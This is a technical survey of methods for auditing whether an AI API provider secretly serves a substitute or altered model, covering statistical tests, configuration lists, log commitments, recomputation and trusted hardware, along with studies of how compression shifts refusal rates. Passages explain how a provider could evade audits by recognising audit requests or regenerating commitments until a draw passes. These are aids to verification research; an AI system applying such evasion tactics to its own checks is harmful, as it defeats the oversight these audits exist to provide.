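The distances are uncertain. For two of the altered models, the estimated distance kept rising until the researchers had used the entire set of prompts, so a tolerance measured on a small sample may not mean the same thing on a large one. The test also depends on a reliable scoring program, and it is not designed to find a backdoor that ordinary prompts never trigger.

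The IRIS researchers tried sequential tests on services that sent 30% of requests meant for Qwen3-8B to another model, with α set at 5% and a limit of 200 requests. A betting test detected more than 99% of these services. It stopped after an average of 28 requests when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and 68 when it was a more distinct model. It flagged 0.45% of honest services. The sequential probability ratio test, an older method that can also stop early in the provider's favour, flagged 2.35%.

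IRIS nevertheless uses a fixed number of requests by default, so that a customer knows the price of an audit and can dispute its design before it begins. An auditor can get some of the advantages of both fixed and sequential tests by calculating the fixed sample size first and using it as the maximum length of a sequential test. As the running example shows, this reduces the test's power somewhat unless the auditor raises the maximum.

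### The cost of each kind of error

The right false-positive rate depends on how common dilution is and how much harm each kind of error does, so statistics alone can't justify choosing 1%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 services divert 5% of their requests, and the auditor tests all 1,000 at a 1% false-positive rate with 95% power. The auditor would flag about 19 of the 20 diluted services and 10 of the 980 honest ones, so about a third of the accusations would be false. If only two of the 1,000 were diluted, more than four out of five accusations would be false.

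The auditor can lower α to 0.1% without collecting more responses. With 20 diluted services, the audits then flag about 17 of them and one honest service. This avoids about nine false accusations but misses about two more diluted services, which is worthwhile unless a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false accusation. The auditor can also keep the power at 95% at this lower α by raising the number of requests per audit from 1,720 to about 2,390.

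A later correction may not undo the damage of falsely accusing a developer of misleading the public about safety. A false accusation also makes the auditor's next one easier to dismiss, even if it is true. If the auditor fails to detect a real substitution, people keep relying on safety results that don't apply to some of the answers they get. This may do little harm if the substitute is an older release that passed similar tests, but it could do a great deal if the substitute has weaker safeguards.

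Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a provider that keeps diverting requests, but also more likely to flag an honest one. Suppose monthly audits are independent, each with 95% power and a 1% false-positive rate. A provider that keeps diverting requests has a 1 in 400 chance of escaping two audits in a row, while an honest provider has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Regular audits therefore make a somewhat higher risk of a miss in each audit more acceptable, but a high false-positive rate less so.

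The balance between the two errors changes when a regulator is deciding whether to rely on a developer's claim. The α that the auditor fixes in advance is then the probability of accepting a service whose diluted share exceeds the limit. An honest developer that fails this test can offer more data and has not been accused of anything. That error mainly causes delay, while the opposite error would let the regulator certify a service that sends some users to an untested model.

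## Honest variation in how a model is served

The thresholds and sample sizes so far assume that honest service has a single atypical rate, p₀. But a provider serving the declared model can choose a different temperature, add a system prompt, penalise repeated words, or store the weights in eight bits instead of sixteen, and each choice changes the text that users get. The serving software can also affect the text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five serving programs with a reference implementation while holding the rest of the set-up fixed. *API-TAIL* cites these experiments as evidence that a model's outputs can change even when its weights and decoding settings stay the same.

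### Testing against every authorised configuration

Let C be the set of authorised configurations, and let P_c be the declared model's distribution of responses in configuration c. The service is honest if its responses come from P_c for some c in C. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis, because many distributions satisfy it. The auditor doesn't know which configuration the provider uses, so the false-positive rate has to stay within its limit in the worst one:

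max over c in C of Pr(flag | c) ≤ α

An auditor who compares the service with only one reference configuration will flag some honest services, and will do so more often as they collect more requests. Suppose the declared model gives atypical responses 5% of the time with its default settings and 6% of the time with a system prompt that the claim allows. The auditor knows only the 5% figure and sets each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

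| Requests | Atypical responses needed to flag | Chance of flagging honest service with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19 | 3% |
| 1,720 | 109 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 552 | 98% |

The threshold, as a share of requests, falls from 9.5% to 6.3% and then to 5.5%, because chance variation shrinks as the sample grows. Once it drops below 6%, the audit flags this honest service more often than not. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *CertClaim* and call it the budget paradox. A test that is certain to detect any difference from one reference configuration, given enough data, will eventually flag every honest service that uses a different one. Collecting more reference responses helped with the calibration errors in the previous section, but it doesn't help here because the 5% accurately measures the wrong configuration.

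Setting the threshold for the worst configuration prevents these false accusations but makes the test less likely to detect a substitute. If that configuration has an honest rate of 6%, the threshold for 1,720 requests rises from 109 to 128. The chance of detecting a substitute that answers 5% of requests, with q = 0.5, then falls from over 90% to about 40%, and raising it to 95% takes about 6,100 requests. If some authorised configuration had an honest rate of 7.25%, the same as the diluted service, no number of requests would be enough. The auditor therefore needs a score that changes little between authorised configurations but a lot when a substitute answers.

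### API-TAIL: removing the shift that all responses share

*API-TAIL* builds such a score from how differently the two kinds of change affect a batch of responses. A new temperature or penalty makes all the responses somewhat more or less probable under the declared model. A substitute that answers 10% of requests makes those responses much less probable and doesn't affect the rest. The method first removes the shift shared by the whole batch, then looks for individual outliers.

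The auditor needs the declared model's weights to calculate the score. Running a returned response through the model gives the probability of every possible token at each position. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ is the average surprisal of the model's own choices there, and σₜ² is their variance, the score is

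z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Suppose the surprisals in a response add up to 61, while tokens sampled from the model at the same positions would have a total surprisal of 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Then z = (61 − 40) / 6 = 3.5. For text that the model generated, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 3 about once in 740 responses. This score doesn't require any local responses, whereas the rank test requires 100 for every audit prompt.

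All of these quantities depend on the temperature at which the auditor evaluates the model. The method tries 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the batch's z scores closest to zero. If the provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, every response looks too surprising at first, and fitting the temperature corrects for this. A few responses from a substitute model barely change the fitted temperature. In a test with long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, a 10% share of substitute responses raised the average fitted temperature only from 0.85 to 0.87.

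The auditor then counts the responses with z above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the researchers generated responses locally in 16 to 19 configurations, which included different temperatures, a default system prompt, compressed weights and several repetition penalties. They simulated 2,000 honest audits in each configuration, recorded the 95th percentile of the count, and used the largest of these percentiles as the threshold. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below about 5% in every configuration tested. For audits of 200 requests, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 responses. If z followed a perfect bell curve, only about 0.3 responses would exceed 3 on average, so nearly all of the threshold allows for departures from the bell curve and for honest changes that cannot be reproduced by changing the temperature.

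The researchers tested two open-weight models, once with short replies at fixed settings and once with longer replies at each provider's default settings. The substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was its previous release, and for Gemma-4-31B it was a related model that is cheaper to run. The table gives the power to detect a substitute diluted to a 10% share.

| Declared model | Replies | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint |
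|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | short | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | long | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-31B | short | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-4-31B | long | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 |

The false-alarm rates come from the 26 honest endpoints in the previous section, whose settings the researchers did not know. The method needed to fit the temperature to each endpoint. When the researchers fixed it at 1 instead, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature at once, and power fell to zero in every row except the one for Gemma's short replies. The method also needed access to the model's weights. With only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, about what some APIs reveal, power for Qwen's long replies fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

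The list of configurations has to include the ones honest providers use. When the researchers left out the five configurations with penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short replies, because that endpoint applies a penalty.

The 26 endpoints were also a selected group, because the researchers set aside ten others that use four-bit weights, add a system prompt or ignore the requested temperature. The audit flagged one endpoint with a documented system prompt 79% of the time on short replies and 99% on long ones. It flagged five Gemma endpoints with four-bit weights between 2% and 53% of the time on long replies, though almost never on short ones. These flags are false alarms only if the claim being audited allows four-bit weights or an added system prompt.

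The audit missed the previous Qwen release on long replies when the developer's own platform served it. Larger samples and shares hardly helped, with power never above 0.07 even at 400 requests and a 25% share. This is a serious gap when auditing a developer, because its old releases are among the most likely substitutes. On short replies at fixed settings, power against the same deployment was 0.42 with 200 requests and 0.71 with 400, so an auditor should send both kinds of request.

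The experiments covered substitutes that answered between 5% and 25% of requests. A substitute that answers every request could be harder for this method to detect than one that answers a quarter, because the fitted temperature would absorb part of the difference. An auditor who suspects full substitution should add a test designed for it.

### CertClaim: writing the configurations into the claim

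Some honest changes are too large for a fitted temperature to account for. A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run tests over many steps, and switching the model's reasoning on or off, for example, can change how it does all of these. Lu and colleagues therefore have the provider claim to serve a named model in one configuration from a fixed list of authorised ones. Each entry specifies the sampling settings, reasoning mode, number format, and any system prompt or other text the provider adds. The list for Qwen3.5-27B has nine entries, including presets with and without reasoning, two system prompts and two eight-bit versions.

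The auditor first runs coding tasks on the declared model in every authorised configuration to collect reference results, then runs similar tasks on the service. One batch contains three types of task, and the auditor runs each twice with one detail changed, such as whether the first test run fails with a temporary error. The auditor scores how the agent works, how many calls it makes and, if the weights are available, how likely its tokens are. The auditor also gathers evidence from prompts outside the coding sessions, including a version of the rank test.

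For each configuration and score, the auditor runs a permutation test, shuffling results only within the same type of task. The auditor combines the p-values within each configuration, with a correction for the number of tests, to get one p-value, p_g, for configuration g. The audit flags the service only if

max over g of p_g ≤ α

Under this rule, the audit flags an honest service with probability at most α. An honest service uses one configuration on the list, and the p-value for that configuration is at or below α with probability at most α. The audit can flag the service only when that p-value is at or below α, whatever the results for the other configurations.

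The auditor has to combine the evidence within each configuration before comparing configurations. Suppose a substitute gives these p-values:

| Evidence | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding behaviour | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Token ranks | 0.001 | 0.50 |

Configuration A cannot account for the token ranks, and B cannot account for the behaviour. The smallest p-value in each column, doubled because there are two tests, is 0.002, so the audit flags the service. If the audit instead picked the best configuration separately for each kind of evidence, both p-values would be 0.50 and the substitute would pass. In one experiment, a provider served a four-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised configuration. The combined rule caught it every time, while picking configurations separately caught it two-thirds of the time.

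Lu and colleagues compared their method with Model Equality Testing, LLMmap, the rank test, IRIS, KBF and AgentProv. KBF tests a model's repeatable wrong answers, and AgentProv tests its choices between equivalent tools. Each of these six methods flagged honest Qwen3.5-27B services in at least one authorised configuration. Model Equality Testing, the rank test and IRIS flagged every honest service that had reasoning switched off.

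The new method's own scores had the same problem when the researchers used only the default configuration as a reference. The scores flagged 68.6% of honest Qwen3.5-27B audits, compared with 1.4% when the reference covered all nine configurations. The experiments also showed the budget paradox. For the scores from coding sessions alone, the average false-positive rate against the default configuration rose from 23.7% with one batch of tasks to 37.0% with four. That average never exceeded 3.9% when the reference covered all the authorised configurations.

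Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.992 for detecting full substitution, and none of the six other methods exceeded 0.77. The full method detected 97% of substitutes at a 1% false-positive rate.

These results need some qualification because the researchers call a method "valid" if the data do not show that its false-positive rate is above 5%, which is a lenient test in small samples. A method could flag five of 36 honest audits (14%) and still count as valid. Their own method's measured false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 7.1%. They also fixed the rule for admitting outside tests after investigating why an earlier version had flagged honest services. They reached the five closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5, through a commercial gateway, so the references are only as reliable as the gateway's labels.

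### What CertClaim can and cannot detect

A substitute has to differ enough from every authorised configuration, not only from the default. If the scores follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, the condition for reliable detection is approximately

|μ_S − μ_g| ≥ σ(z₁ + z₂)√(1/(3K) + 1/(3n)) for every g

Here μ_S and μ_g are the average scores of the substitute and of the declared model in configuration g, K is the number of audit batches, and n is the number of reference batches in each configuration. Each 3 is the number of task types. The multiplier z₁ corrects for the number of tests, and z₂ for the number of configurations. With α at 5%, 95% power, six scores, two kinds of separate probe and nine configurations, z₁ is about 3.2 and z₂ about 2.5. With eight reference batches per configuration, the substitute's average score has to differ from the declared model's by at least 3.5σ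 in every configuration for one audit batch to be enough, and by 2.0σ for four. Even unlimited auditing would not lower the requirement below 1.2σ, because the reference sample is still small.

There is also a limit for any test that controls false positives in every authorised configuration. If D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the substitute and an authorised configuration (the average evidence that one observation gives against that configuration), the auditor needs at least

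N ≥ 2(1 − α − β)² / D

observations, where β is the probability of a miss. With both error rates at 5% and D = 0.001, that is 1,620. Adding a configuration to the list can only reduce D or leave it unchanged, so a longer list never makes a substitute easier to catch. In the experiments, the method missed blends in which 10% or 25% of each weight came from the previous release of Devstral, a coding model, because the blends differed from the declared model less than the authorised changes did.

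Partial substitution is harder to detect, as it is with every other method. When half the traffic went to a substitute, one batch of tasks caught 83% to 100% of the diluted services across settings, and four batches caught them all. When the share was 25% or 30%, one batch caught 50% to 100%. The hardest case to detect was a service that sent 30% of its GPT-5.6 Sol calls to GPT-5.4 Mini, which even four batches caught only half the time. The published rates are rough, since they are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests about a dozen audits per setting.

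None of these experiments went as low as the 5% share in the running example. If a provider assigns whole sessions to a substitute at random, the average difference in scores is proportional to the substitute's share, ε, and the number of batches needed grows as 1/ε². An auditor would therefore need about 25 times as many batches to find a 5% share as a 25% share.

A provider could also evade an audit by recognising its requests and answering them with the genuine model. When a simulated provider did this for half of the separate probes, detection of the four-bit copy fell from 100% to 15%. A simple text classifier given ten leaked audits identified at least 99.6% of coding tasks written for the audit, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. It did no better than chance when the audit tasks were real bug reports from the same software projects as the ordinary requests. An auditor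 should therefore draw tasks from the projects that users of the service are working on.

### Why the papers disagree

Model Equality Testing looks excellent in some of these papers and useless in others.

| Who ran it | Reference | What it had to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, its developers | full-precision weights | compressed and watermarked copies, every request | median power 77% |
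| *API-TAIL* | all permitted configurations | 10% substitution | power 0 |
| Lu and colleagues | default configuration | other models and altered copies of Qwen3-Coder, every request | flagged all substitutes, but also 76% of honest audits |
| Lu and colleagues | all authorised configurations | substitutes for five closed models, every request | AUROC 1.00 |

These results are consistent because the references and the substitutes differ. With a single reference, the test is sensitive to every change, including honest ones. With a threshold high enough for the worst honest configuration, it can still detect a completely different model that answers every request, but not the weak signal from one that answers 10% of them. Even with the longer list of references, the test's AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, for a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed.

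The rank test shows the same trade-off. Lu and colleagues found that it flagged 70% of honest Qwen3.5-27B audits with a single reference. In *API-TAIL*, with thresholds set for all permitted configurations, it flagged at most 0.3% of honest audits but had no power to detect a 10% share. Both papers used adapted or rebuilt versions of the test, so those changes could account for some of its weakness.

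IRIS's data partly support its rivals' criticism. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports that the audit flagged the same model 8% of the time after a small change in temperature, 60% at a temperature of zero, and 61% after a change in reasoning effort. It flagged real substitutes 78% of the time. The paper concludes that the audit is specific to substitution, which is fair for small temperature changes. But a customer could not use this test to tell a change in reasoning effort from a new model, and many providers let reasoning effort vary.

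The *API-TAIL* researchers work at TokenRhythm Technologies, and the *CertClaim* researchers are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the AI company StepFun. A company can do sound research on its own market, but each group chose the models, honest configurations and rival methods for its own comparison. Neither tested the other's method, and no independent group has compared the two. A fair comparison would fix the list of configurations, the diluted shares and the false-positive limit before testing began.

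The two papers define honest service differently. *API-TAIL* counts weights compressed to four-bit integers as a legitimate configuration, but Lu and colleagues treat the official four-bit release of Qwen3.5-27B as a substitute. The same service could therefore be honest under one paper's definition and dishonest under the other's, and no statistical test can settle which definition is right.

### When a difference matters for safety

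The distance between a service's behaviour and the reference is a poor guide to whether the service is safe. Lu and colleagues measured how far the behaviour of coding agents running Qwen3.5-27B moved from that of the default configuration, on a scale where ordinary variation is about 1. Median distances were between 4.6 and 13.5 for three authorised changes, and between 1.7 and 3.1 for three altered versions of the model (a four-bit copy, an edit designed to preserve behaviour, and a version with its refusals removed).

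A safety regulator would most want to catch the third altered version. It looked almost normal because coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to refuse. A single batch of coding sessions detected it only about 22% of the time, though four batches always did. An auditor who accepted every difference no larger than the largest authorised one, an approach similar to Richter and colleagues' tolerance, would have passed all three altered versions. Questions about harmful requests, such as those Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used as fingerprints, would probably have exposed the missing refusals quickly.

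Compressing a model's weights can cause the opposite problem, changing its text a lot without making it less safe. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. In a test that forced each model to begin with a compliant phrase, at most 35% of the eight-bit copies' replies matched the original's word for word. The verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for up to 10% of the prompts. But the changes went both ways, and the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly for any of the three models. A sensitive identity test might flag these copies even though the average result of this safety test still applied.

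Four-bit copies were less predictable. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at four bits. The four-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so the lower compliance rate alone doesn't show that it was safer. In the forced-start test, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an automated judge, and human labels suggested a larger rise. Another four-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model's results, so "four-bit" is too vague a description for a list of authorised configurations.

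Ordinary quality checks don't reliably reveal these changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format, using models of up to seven billion parameters. In ten of them, quality scores stayed roughly level or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular ways of compressing weights to four bits. Five- to eight-bit formats from another widely used family changed refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points.

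Averages over models can hide changes too. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often small models refused harmless requests. Going from 16 bits to four, the refusal rate rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen2.5 model and fell by 15.2 points in another, but the pooled rate barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%. No eight-bit change was statistically significant.

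A provider can change which requests a model refuses without altering its weights, so a hash of the weights would not reveal the change. While a model writes, the server keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a store called the KV cache, and compressing this cache saves memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested the effect on refusals with a benchmark of harmful requests. At eight bits, refusal rates moved by less than 2 points in each of six models. At four bits, Mistral-7B's rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. At two bits, Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

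### What should count as a new version

This evidence is a good reason to treat a four-bit copy as a new version until someone has tested it. The compression's effect on refusals can be large, can go in either direction, and is hard to predict from the number of bits or from quality scores. The case for treating eight-bit copies the same way is weaker, because these studies found only small changes in average refusal rates. However, all the models studied are far smaller than the leading ones, which might respond differently to compression.

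System prompts are harder to classify, because a prompt can contain anything from today's date to an instruction to comply with every request. Developers change them often, sometimes to fix a safety problem, and requiring a full evaluation each time would delay the fixes. Allowing any system prompt would be worse, because a provider could remove most of a model's caution and still truthfully claim to run the tested version. The auditor would also have to set the threshold for a mismatch high enough to allow for the strangest permitted prompt.

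Developers could use a shorter test to decide which changes need a full evaluation. Kaya recommends comparing each compressed copy with its original on the same prompts, and the same design would work for a new system prompt. If a change reverses the verdict on 10% of prompts, equally in both directions, a test with about 520 prompts has a 95% chance of showing that the refusal rate has moved by less than 5 points. If it reverses 20%, the test needs about 1,040 prompts. A developer could run this in an afternoon. The test would miss rare failures and changes in dangerous capabilities, so a system prompt that gives the model new tools or a new role would still need a fuller evaluation.

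The developer would then authorise only configurations that had passed one of these tests, and publish the list with the results. An auditor needs that list anyway to define the composite null, and keeping it short preserves the audit's power. A provider would have to test a new configuration before adding it, instead of explaining after an audit that the difference was harmless.

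## Records, recomputation and trusted hardware inside the provider

A provider that recognises or expects an audit can weaken any evidence from text alone. If the provider cooperates, the auditor can instead check the provider's records against the tested weights. The evaluators compute a hash of those weights, and the provider commits to a log of every request. Someone outside the company then draws requests from the log at random, and a trusted party reruns them on the tested weights.

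### Fixing the weights and the log

If the evaluators publish a cryptographic hash of the weights on the day they test them, anyone who later receives a file of weights can check whether it is the tested one. Nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, and the hash does not reveal the weights.

The hash also doesn't show which file the provider uses to answer users, and it covers only what the evaluators put into it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), which presents a method for proving a model's computations, lists what a registry would have to fix besides the main weights, including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing each token and the software version. To cover the whole served system, a developer would have to add the system prompt, the filter settings and the routing rules. A four-bit copy has a different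 hash from the original, so the developer needs a separate hash for each number format that its claim allows.

For the second step, the provider logs each request with its prompt, settings and response. At the end of the day, it hashes each entry to produce a code, then hashes the codes in pairs, repeating this until one code is left. Publishing that code commits the provider to the entire log, because changing any entry would change the code. To reveal one entry out of ten million, the provider shows the auditor that entry and the 24 codes that link it to the published one. The other entries stay hidden as long as each includes a random number, which stops anyone from guessing an entry's contents and checking the guess.

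An auditor can use a committed log to check only that the provider has not edited it since publishing the commitment. Recomputation tests whether an entry was false when the provider wrote it, but it cannot test requests that were never logged. If a provider diverts 5% of its requests and logs only the other 95%, every request in the log will pass.

### Counting the missing requests

To find missing requests, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log. *IMMACULATE* has a feature that could help, although it was intended for another purpose. With each response, the provider returns a commitment to the model's internal token scores, and the customer can keep this commitment. If it were signed and also identified the response's log entry, it could serve as a receipt. An auditor could collect receipts from customers and ask the provider for the matching entries. A valid receipt with no matching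 entry would prove that the provider had left a request out of the log.

If 5% of requests are missing, 59 randomly chosen receipts have a 95% chance of including at least one missing request, by the same formula as for perfect recognition. The receipts have to be a fair sample of everyone's requests, so the auditor should recruit customers in advance, as with donated conversations.

Auditors can also compare the provider's log with independent totals, such as the invoices of customers who pay by the token. A cloud company that resells a model could keep its own count of requests. A log that is 5% short would stand out, but a gap of 0.1% could come from retries or refunds. Flat-rate subscriptions don't bill for each request, so their invoices can't be used for this check.

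These checks put a limit on the diluted share even when the log is incomplete. If the log covers a share c of all requests, and at most a share u of the logged requests went to a substitute, then

ε ≤ (1 − c) + cu

If the auditor checks 299 receipts and finds a log entry for each, then recomputes 299 logged responses and finds that all match, two conclusions follow, each with 95% confidence. Fewer than 1% of requests are missing from the log, and a substitute answered fewer than 1% of the logged requests. Even if a substitute also answered every missing request, it answered fewer than 2% of all requests. The confidence in this total is at least 90%, because either of the first two conclusions could be wrong.

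### Drawing after the commitment

A provider that knew which entries the auditor would draw could make sure those were correct, so it has to publish the commitment before the draw. Lim and Yong point out that this order is not enough if the draw is calculated from the commitment itself, a common shortcut that avoids the need for a second party. The provider could then check the draw before publishing and replace the commitment if the draw would expose it. If a draw catches a dishonest provider 95% of the time, the provider would need only about 20 attempts on average to get one that does not. In Lim and Yong's test with GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

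The randomness therefore has to come from outside the provider. The auditor can choose a random number after receiving the commitment, or both sides can agree in advance on a particular future value from a public source of random numbers. An outsider also has to record only one commitment for each period and refuse replacements, because a provider with several on file could later pick the most convenient one.

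The provider may still refuse to open an entry after seeing the draw. The audit plan should state in advance how to treat a refusal. The safest rule is to count the entry as a diverted request unless the provider can document an innocent reason.

In *IMMACULATE*, the auditor instead sends requests as an ordinary customer and asks for proof only after receiving the responses and commitments. This does not require a log of everyone's traffic, but it tests only the auditor's own requests, which again may not represent other people's.

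### Recomputing a response despite numerical noise

Rerunning a prompt and comparing the two texts does not reliably show whether the same model produced both, because processors round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. This can change one token, after which the rest of the text can differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on Qwen3-235B gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

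The auditor can avoid this by giving the model the prompt together with the logged response. The model then calculates, in one pass, its scores for every possible token at each position, given the logged text before it. An early difference therefore no longer affects the rest. Processing text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it token by token.

Karvonen and colleagues' first method, Token-DiFR, also removes the randomness of sampling. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. If ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is its random number and T is the temperature, the total is

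zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The auditor subtracts the total of the token in the log from the highest total of any token. If the logged token has the highest total, the difference is zero. Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.2 for "at", 5.1 for "on" and 2.2 for "under". If the log contains "on", the difference is 0.1, which rounding could easily cause. If it contains "under", the difference is 3.0, which is much harder to explain. The auditor caps very large differences, then averages all the differences over many tokens.

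When the provider is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. But a slightly altered model often matches more than 95%, so the auditor needs a fairly long text to tell the two apart. Karvonen and colleagues generated about a million tokens with each of nine configurations of three models. The table gives results for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figures are AUROCs that count only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 1%, scaled so that guessing still gives about 0.5.

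| What differs from the declared configuration | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Four-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Eight-bit KV cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure for four-bit weights, an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, includes thresholds that would falsely accuse far more honest providers. The method missed the small temperature change because the researchers pooled honest results from different types of GPU, which widened the range of acceptable behaviour. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, the method detected even this change with a few thousand tokens.

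Recomputation therefore doesn't remove the problem of authorised configurations. One honest set-up of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which used different serving software, differed from the reference about as much as the version with an eight-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left this set-up out of their main honest group and say the user can decide whether to accept such differences.

They also tried the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. Groq's responses were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to an 8-bit copy, the precision it advertised. Responses from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. Even with recomputation, then, a change of prompt can look like a change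 of weights if the log does not contain the full prompt.

Providers often speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to verify speculative decoding but have not tested it. Their method would require the provider to record how it chose each token.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

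*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider also save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last internal layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. The auditor runs the text through the tested weights and checks the same numbers against the fingerprint. Large numbers work well because rounding affects them less than small ones.

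Ong and colleagues allow up to 38 of the 128 numbers to differ in order of magnitude. Honest runs with different GPUs and software never had more than 28 such mismatches. There were at least 125 when another model had written the text, and at least 67 when someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt. The method made no errors, but the researchers chose the threshold after looking at some of the same results, so this isn't an independent measurement of its error rate. Still, the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough to make the result convincing for changes of this size. The gap was small for eight-bit weights, and Ong and colleagues doubt the method can recognise them reliably across different hardware.

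Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the internal numbers by random projection, which mixes thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving distances. Using four tokens, it perfectly separated four-bit copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest runs, and it needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

A matching fingerprint proves that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would gain little by running another model's text through the declared model, since it would still have to pay to run the declared model. This is a good argument about providers trying to save money, but it is weaker for a safety audit, because a developer might prefer a different model for other reasons, such as fewer refusals. Token-DiFR checks whether the declared model generated the text,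 so a safety auditor should ask for the seeds as well as the fingerprints.

Fingerprint checks have already worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model on responses from computers that the project did not trust. Checking a batch of responses was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. The project rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Random checks were enough to give contributors a reason to be honest on every batch, because they did not know which ones the project would check.

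### How many drawn requests the auditor needs

If recomputation recognises every substitute response and never flags an honest one, the auditor in the running example needs to draw only 59 requests for a 95% chance of detecting substitution in 5% of requests, compared with about 1,720 for the text-only count. The auditor no longer needs to know which substitute the provider might use, or to find prompts that separate it from the declared model. Drawing requests at random from the log also removes the doubt about whether the provider treats the auditor's account differently.

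The published error rates don't quite justify this figure. If each recomputed response has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 59 honest responses will produce at least one flag in 45% of audits. As with the single-response design, keeping the false-positive rate for the whole audit at 1% requires a far lower rate per response, here about 1 in 5,900. Demonstrating that rate would take about 18,000 honest responses without a flag.

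The auditor can instead draw a few more requests. With a 1% rate of false flags and perfect recognition of substitutes, 180 requests are enough if the auditor fails the service only after six flags. That is still about a tenth of the text-only sample. With the provider's cooperation, the auditor can also ask to have a flagged calculation repeated on the same type of GPU, using software that always performs operations in the same order. An honest response should then match exactly.

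*IMMACULATE* gives a less favourable example because it sets a very strict threshold for each response. With an estimated false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, it caught 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from an eight-bit copy. If 5% of responses came from the substituted model, then at the lowest of these detection rates the auditor would need about 140 requests to catch the smaller model and about 4,600 to catch the eight-bit copy.

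### What trusted hardware can confirm

Trusted hardware can confirm what a server is running before it answers, whereas recomputation checks responses afterwards. A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read or change. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software being loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending any data.

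On the servers studied in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the attestation has two parts, one from Intel's processor, which covers the software on the virtual machine, and one from NVIDIA's GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after both have been verified. The links between the chips are also encrypted.

The signature identifies the software that started, but the auditor still needs to know what that software does. Cai and colleagues conclude that providers would need open-source serving software and a way to publish and verify the hashes of their models. If the weights load after the software starts, the software has to compute their hash and run them only if it matches the expected one. It also has to control the system prompt and the settings, or those could change without affecting the attestation.

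An attestation covers one machine, so a provider could truthfully attest 95% of its servers and answer some requests on the rest. To rule this out, the auditor would need to check that every response is signed with a key that exists only inside an attested machine. Trusted hardware can therefore replace recomputation, but the auditor still needs receipts or another way to count requests.

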